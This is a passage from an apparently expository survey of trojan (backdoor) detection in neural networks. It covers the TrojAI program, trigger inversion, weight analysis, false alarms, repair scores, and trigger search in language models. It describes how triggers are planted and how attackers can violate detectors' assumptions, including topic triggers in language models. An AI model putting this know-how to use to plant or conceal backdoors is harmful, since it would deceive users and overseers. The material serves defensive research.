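Someone checking only accuracy could have missed the fault. On normal test images, the biased network ranked a random patient with atelectasis above one without it 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary network. On test images with the same bias as its training data, the biased network's figure was 81%, and a hospital whose records had this bias would have seen only this higher figure.

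An analyst with expert knowledge might have noticed the problem without comparing the biased network to the ordinary one. All five top sentences for the biased network described tubes or other devices, and a radiologist would know that these aren't signs of a collapsed lung. The ordinary network's 13 sentences about devices would be harder to judge, because they could reflect a weaker version of the same shortcut or just errors in the conversion from CLIP.

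### When a clean network is available

The two entries that found all four secret triggers both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. The competition suited this method unusually well, because the organizers had planted the trojans by briefly fine-tuning an existing ResNet50. A standard pretrained network therefore probably differed from the trojaned one in little besides the trojans. FEUD and Prototype Generation each found three triggers without a clean network, so having one isn't essential. The difference of one trigger is too small to measure how much a clean network helps.

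A company that adapts a public model, or pays someone else to do it, has such a network if it keeps the original. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) introduces MIST, a detector for this situation. Across 32 combinations of attack and dataset, MIST was more accurate than every competing method in 24 and tied with the best in seven. The competing methods, which included Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, had no clean network, so MIST's advantage may come partly from this extra information. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses the original pretrained model in a similar way to check models that process both images and text.

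*DeBackdoor* assumes the opposite situation, where a developer receives a finished model and a few clean images but has no other networks to compare it with. Training a clean network for comparison would require suitable data, and that network would differ from the suspect one in more than the trojan, a problem that also limits Borji's averages.

Even with a good reference network, the comparison can miss faults that both networks share. If the public model already contained the trojan, subtracting its sensitivities would remove the evidence of it. Likewise, if both networks have a natural vulnerability, such as mistaking a bee for a fly when a traffic light is in the image, the comparison gives no reason to suspect the traffic light.

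## The TrojAI program and clean networks that look trojaned

A buyer who receives a finished network often has no clean copy to compare it with. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) designed its TrojAI program for this situation. From 2020 it paid several research teams to write detectors, programs that examine a network and return the probability that it contains a trojan. In the program's final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe how these detectors performed and explain that false alarms were a problem throughout because clean networks can have weaknesses that closely resemble planted ones.

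### Hidden networks and two ways of scoring

NIST and its partners built 19,264 networks for the program, about half of them trojaned. Each round covered one task, such as recognizing traffic signs, finding objects in photographs or answering questions about a text. The organizers usually divided a round's networks into three sets. They published the training set so teams could develop their detectors on it. They kept the test set secret and ran the teams' detectors on it using machines without an internet connection. They used a second secret set, the holdout set, to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set by submitting many versions.

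In the image rounds, the triggers were either colored polygons or photo filters that changed the whole image. Some polygons worked only on one source class, in one part of the image, or in one color. When a trigger had one source class, the organizers also put its polygon on correctly labeled signs of other classes, much as Casper and colleagues did for their class-universal trojans.

The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If p is the detector's probability that a network is trojaned, then

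loss = −log p for a trojaned network, and −log(1 − p) for a clean one

Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was about half of that. Wrong answers add more loss the more confident they are. Giving a clean network a 0.99 probability of being trojaned results in a loss of 4.61, compared with 2.30 for a probability of 0.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans.

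The program later switched to AUC, which depends only on how consistently trojaned networks get higher scores than clean ones. A detector can therefore reach an AUC of 1.00 and still leave a buyer with a single network unsure what score should count as trojaned.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most detectors used either trigger inversion, as in Neural Cleanse, or weight analysis, which looks for traces of a trojan in the weights alone. For example, when a trigger works on any image, the network must map a much wider range of latents to the target class than to the others, so the weights that compute that class's score often have an unusually large sum. More general versions train a classifier on many such statistics, or on the weights themselves, from example networks.

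Weight analysis is faster, but Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as networks grew. In a large network, a trojan can consist of many small changes to the weights, each hard to notice. The classifier used in weight analysis also has more weights as input, and with only a few hundred example networks, some weights will separate clean networks from trojaned ones by chance. Inversion is less affected by these problems because it looks for the trojan's effects rather than its location in the weights.

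The scores are more mixed than this judgment suggests. The table compares the best listed inversion result with logistic regression on the weights in three rounds. The first number is the AUC, and the second is the cross-entropy:

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Logistic regression on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.26 |
| 11 | Traffic sign classification | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.10 |
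| 13 | Object detection | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 1.14 |

Weight analysis matched inversion on AUC in Round 10 and clearly beat it in Round 11, but in Round 13 it was hardly better than guessing, though another weight-based detector reached 0.75. A likely reason is that Round 13 used several network designs and datasets, while Round 10 used two designs and one dataset, so a classifier in Round 13 had less chance to learn what traces a trojan leaves in any one kind of network.

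Weight analysis also works better when networks start from the same pretrained weights, as they typically did in these rounds. Otherwise, the same feature can end up in a different place in each network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's outputs. On digit classifiers from another competition, which had started from random weights, logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights within each layer by value raised the AUC to 0.87.

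The filters may also have made Round 11 easier, since detection accuracy fell by more than 20% on trojaned networks that had no filter trigger. But people in the earlier survey of interpretability tools could hardly ever identify triggers that changed the style of the whole image, so a trigger that is easy to detect can evidently still be hard to describe.

The case for inversion also depends on what counts as inversion. Reese and colleagues list results from 17 rounds as inversion, but some come from a detector that measures how agents in simple grid worlds respond to small changes in their input, without ever reconstructing a trigger.

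### Choosing where to search

Inversion is slow mainly because it requires many searches, and Neural Cleanse finishes all of them before comparing the results. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) introduced K-Arm, which spends more time on the promising classes. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among K slot machines while still learning how much each one pays.

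K-Arm optimizes one class's candidate trigger for a short time, then decides which class to try next. It favors classes whose trigger is small or has been shrinking quickly. If one class's mask has gone from 400 pixels to 390 and another's from 900 to 600, K-Arm may well continue with the second, even though it is still larger, because a planted trigger is usually easier to optimize than a natural one. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm can return to a class that starts badly. In one TrojAI network, the target class's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimization, but it eventually stood out for its small size.

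According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two other inversion methods, Neural Cleanse and ABS, and was slightly more accurate. The Purdue team that developed K-Arm reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image rounds, though the team's other methods may have contributed.

TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI, is designed to produce better candidates. A mask of 40 pixels could be one solid polygon or 40 separate dots, and a penalty on size would be the same for both. TopoTrigger adds a penalty on the number of separate pieces. Because mask values range from 0 to 1, that number depends on the cutoff above which a pixel counts as part of the mask. TopoTrigger uses persistent homology, a technique that tracks how pieces appear and merge as the cutoff changes. This gives the optimizer a penalty it can reduce gradually, whereas a simple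 count would jump between whole numbers.

The first pattern that works may be adversarial noise or may lead to a class the attacker didn't choose, so TopoTrigger also runs the search several times and penalizes candidates that resemble earlier ones in shape or color. A neural network then evaluates the candidates by their shape, color, number of pieces and success at changing labels.

On networks from Rounds 1 and 4, TopoTrigger did significantly better than other methods published at the time, and both penalties contributed. SRI's best inversion AUC rose from 0.88 in Round 2 to 0.93 in Round 4. But the judging network has to learn from labeled examples of clean and trojaned networks, and its accuracy rose by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of examples.

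### Clean networks that half the teams flagged

Even a compact candidate that works on every image may come from a clean network. To study false alarms, evaluators at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory checked each team's best detector in Rounds 1 to 12 on the clean test networks. For 126 of the 1,730 networks, or 7%, at least half the teams' detectors wrongly reported a trojan. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the 12 rounds. Some rounds covered text or object detection. In the five image classification rounds, the shares were 14%, 3%, 8%, 4% and 1%.

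Some agreement between detectors would occur by chance. If six detectors each flagged 20% of clean networks at random, at least three would flag any given clean network about 10% of the time. So the misjudged networks may have nothing in common.

The evaluators therefore looked for training settings that set these networks apart, comparing each group with 10,000 random groups of the same size. In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher for the misjudged networks. The same was true in Round 5, a text round. Half of the misjudged networks in that round had also been trained on the same one of the organizers' 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews.

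This is weak evidence about the cause. The patterns varied between rounds, and many clean networks with the same settings caused no false alarms. At the 5% threshold the evaluators used, about one in 20 irrelevant settings would stand out by chance. Reese and colleagues describe the misjudged networks only as candidates for natural vulnerabilities. A misjudged network may have a real trigger-like weakness, or it may just differ from the networks on which the teams developed their detectors.

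### Patch attacks on clean and trojaned networks

The evaluators looked for natural vulnerabilities more directly by attacking the traffic sign classifiers of Round 11. They optimized patches to make each network consistently give the same wrong answer for signs of one class. They tried three patch sizes and two positions, on the sign and in the top right corner of the picture. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted polygons did.

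Large patches worked on most networks, whether clean or trojaned. Small patches in the corner typically changed the answer on less than 20% of images. On average, clean networks were slightly easier to fool than trojaned ones. But only trojaned networks had small patches on the sign with unusually high success rates, and many of these patches reproduced the planted trigger.

The evaluators examined the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned networks. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong class as the trigger, and most of those resembled it. When the source class had no trigger, 18% led to the target class of some planted trigger. In one case, a small patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted filter trigger. Ordinary patch attacks therefore often recovered the trigger or its effect, although the evaluators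 had made this easier by matching the patches' size and position to the polygon triggers.

After the evaluators removed the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, success rates on clean and trojaned networks were similar. They also replaced the optimized patches with other content. In almost every case, small patches of random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign succeeded on less than 10% of images. Black patches on the sign did somewhat better, perhaps because they stood out more, but optimized patches always did best. The clean networks were therefore vulnerable to specific patterns and not just to having part of the sign covered.

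Reese and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses are less severe than planted triggers, which nearly always work, and that they don't appear to have distorted the program's scores. But Round 11 was a poor choice for testing the effect on scores, because only one of its 108 clean networks had misled half the teams, compared with seven of 50 in Round 1. One such network is too few to tell whether the networks that cause false alarms have stronger natural triggers than the rest. Repeating the attacks on the Round 1 networks would be more informative.

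### Weaknesses found by comparing error rates

An attacker can exploit a natural vulnerability without synthesizing a patch. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility and has learned that playing fields indicate a school. Someone could disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it, much as a photograph of a traffic light disguised a bee.

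The evaluators proposed finding such weaknesses by comparing a network's error rates on ordinary images. Let p be the error rate on n images of a class taken under one condition, p′ the rate on n′ images taken under another, and p* the rate on all of them together. They compute

z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

If a model misclassifies 40 of 100 cloudy images and 20 of 100 clear ones, the error rates differ by about 3.1 standard errors (z ≈ 3.1), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluators applied this test to a vision transformer that sorts satellite images into about 60 categories. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors.

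They had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme one, but that selection alone can't explain such a large difference. Its meaning is less clear, because the method assumes that the recorded conditions are independent, and imaging satellites tend to pass over a region at about the same hour. Time of day could therefore indicate location, and the network might be reacting to desert terrain, for example. To learn why the network fails more often under this condition, someone would still have to change one visible property at a time.

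### Comparing a trigger with the features that separate two classes

*EX-RAY* (2021) introduced a filter, Ex-Ray, that tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones by what they do inside the network. It starts with a trigger that another detector has reconstructed, which makes the network classify images of class V as class T. In a layer that represents fairly abstract features, it looks for the smallest set of latents that works in both directions:

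- If images of V receive these latents from images of T, the network answers T.
- If images of T receive these latents from images of V, the network answers V.

These latents represent the difference between the two classes. Ex-Ray then makes the same comparison between images of V with and without the trigger. Suppose latents 3, 8 and 12 separate the two classes. If the trigger works through latents 3 and 8, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural, because it changes what the network normally uses to tell V from T. If it works through latents 40 and 41, Ex-Ray classifies it as planted.

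According to Reese and colleagues, Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%, Neural Cleanse by 25%, and a detector from SRI by 2% to 15%. They also write that natural triggers are common in networks without adversarial training, such as those in Round 2. This is hard to reconcile with the false alarm study. In that study, misjudged networks tended to have had stronger adversarial training, and only two of the 72 clean networks in Round 2 misled half the teams. Perhaps different networks misled different teams, or the best detectors in that round already filtered out natural triggers.

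*EX-RAY* describes two failures of its detection method. In one clean network, the two classes were traffic signs that looked almost the same, down to the central symbol. Almost any small change could turn one into the other, so the reconstructed trigger had little to do with the features that distinguish the signs, and Ex-Ray failed to identify it as natural. In a trojaned network, the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon. The trigger used much the same features as the border, so Ex-Ray classified the network as clean.

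### Why the two can't be told apart in general

A better filter might handle the red polygon. But no filter can work in every case if Khaddaj and colleagues are right that distinguishing trojans from natural features requires assumptions about the attack or the data.

In a training set, 400 photographs of frogs might contain a smiley. An attacker may have pasted it there to plant a trigger, or the photographs may come from a website that uses a smiley as its logo. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, the same training process produces the same network. A program that examines only the data and the network must then give the same answer in both cases about whether the network is trojaned, so it will be wrong in one of them.

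Every detector therefore depends on an assumption about trojans. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, TopoTrigger on it having few separate pieces, and Ex-Ray on it not using the features that normally separate the classes. Weight analysis relies on new trojans leaving traces like those in the example networks. The detector that Khaddaj and colleagues propose relies on the trigger being the strongest feature in the training data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to build a trojan that violates it, and a clean network can satisfy it by accident. Theoretical work has also shown that, at least for some kinds of network, an attacker can use cryptography to plant trojans that no efficient test can detect.

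The argument doesn't rule out evidence from outside the network, such as records of where the training data came from. It also matters less to someone who wants to know how a network fails. If a smiley makes a network classify pictures of other things as bullfrogs, the network needs repair whether or not anyone intended the error.

TrojAI scored detectors on whether they could tell if someone had planted a trojan. A detector therefore lost points for finding a strong natural trigger in a clean network, even though the trigger was a real weakness. This scoring is reasonable for a program about sabotage, but it may understate how useful inversion is for finding failures in general.

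### Removing trojans

Late in the program, the teams also tried to repair trojaned networks. The organizers scored a repair by

fidelity = (share by which the trigger's success rate falls) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the image round, pruning weights scored 0.52. A method from SRI scored at least 0.94 by correcting the latents for each image as the network processed it. But SRI had trained the correcting program on 288 similar traffic sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and the method leaves the trojan in the original weights. Reese and colleagues think nobody has solved the problem of removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

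The results for language models were much worse. For a clean network, the organizers set the first factor to 1, so a repair that changes nothing gets full marks on every clean network and zero on every trojaned one. The published averages imply that about 43% of the test networks were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after its repairs. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but the models' score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

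### Finding triggers in language models

Detectors at first seemed to work better on language models, with four teams reaching an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 round. But the test set had only 12 models, and the triggers were fixed phrases that produced fixed responses. The models had learned these phrases so thoroughly in the extra training that they would often complete one when given its first word.

The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, searched for the response the attacker had planted instead of the trigger. It tried possible first words and checked whether the model gave unusually high probability to the words that followed. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it works only if the attacker fixed the response word for word.

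The evaluators then ran the four detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell roughly to random guessing. The drop was small in an earlier round on question answering, so weaker trojans aren't always much harder to detect.

Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for today's large models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation. Members of the program's evaluation team have planted trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science. A search for the exact words of such a trigger would have no single right answer.
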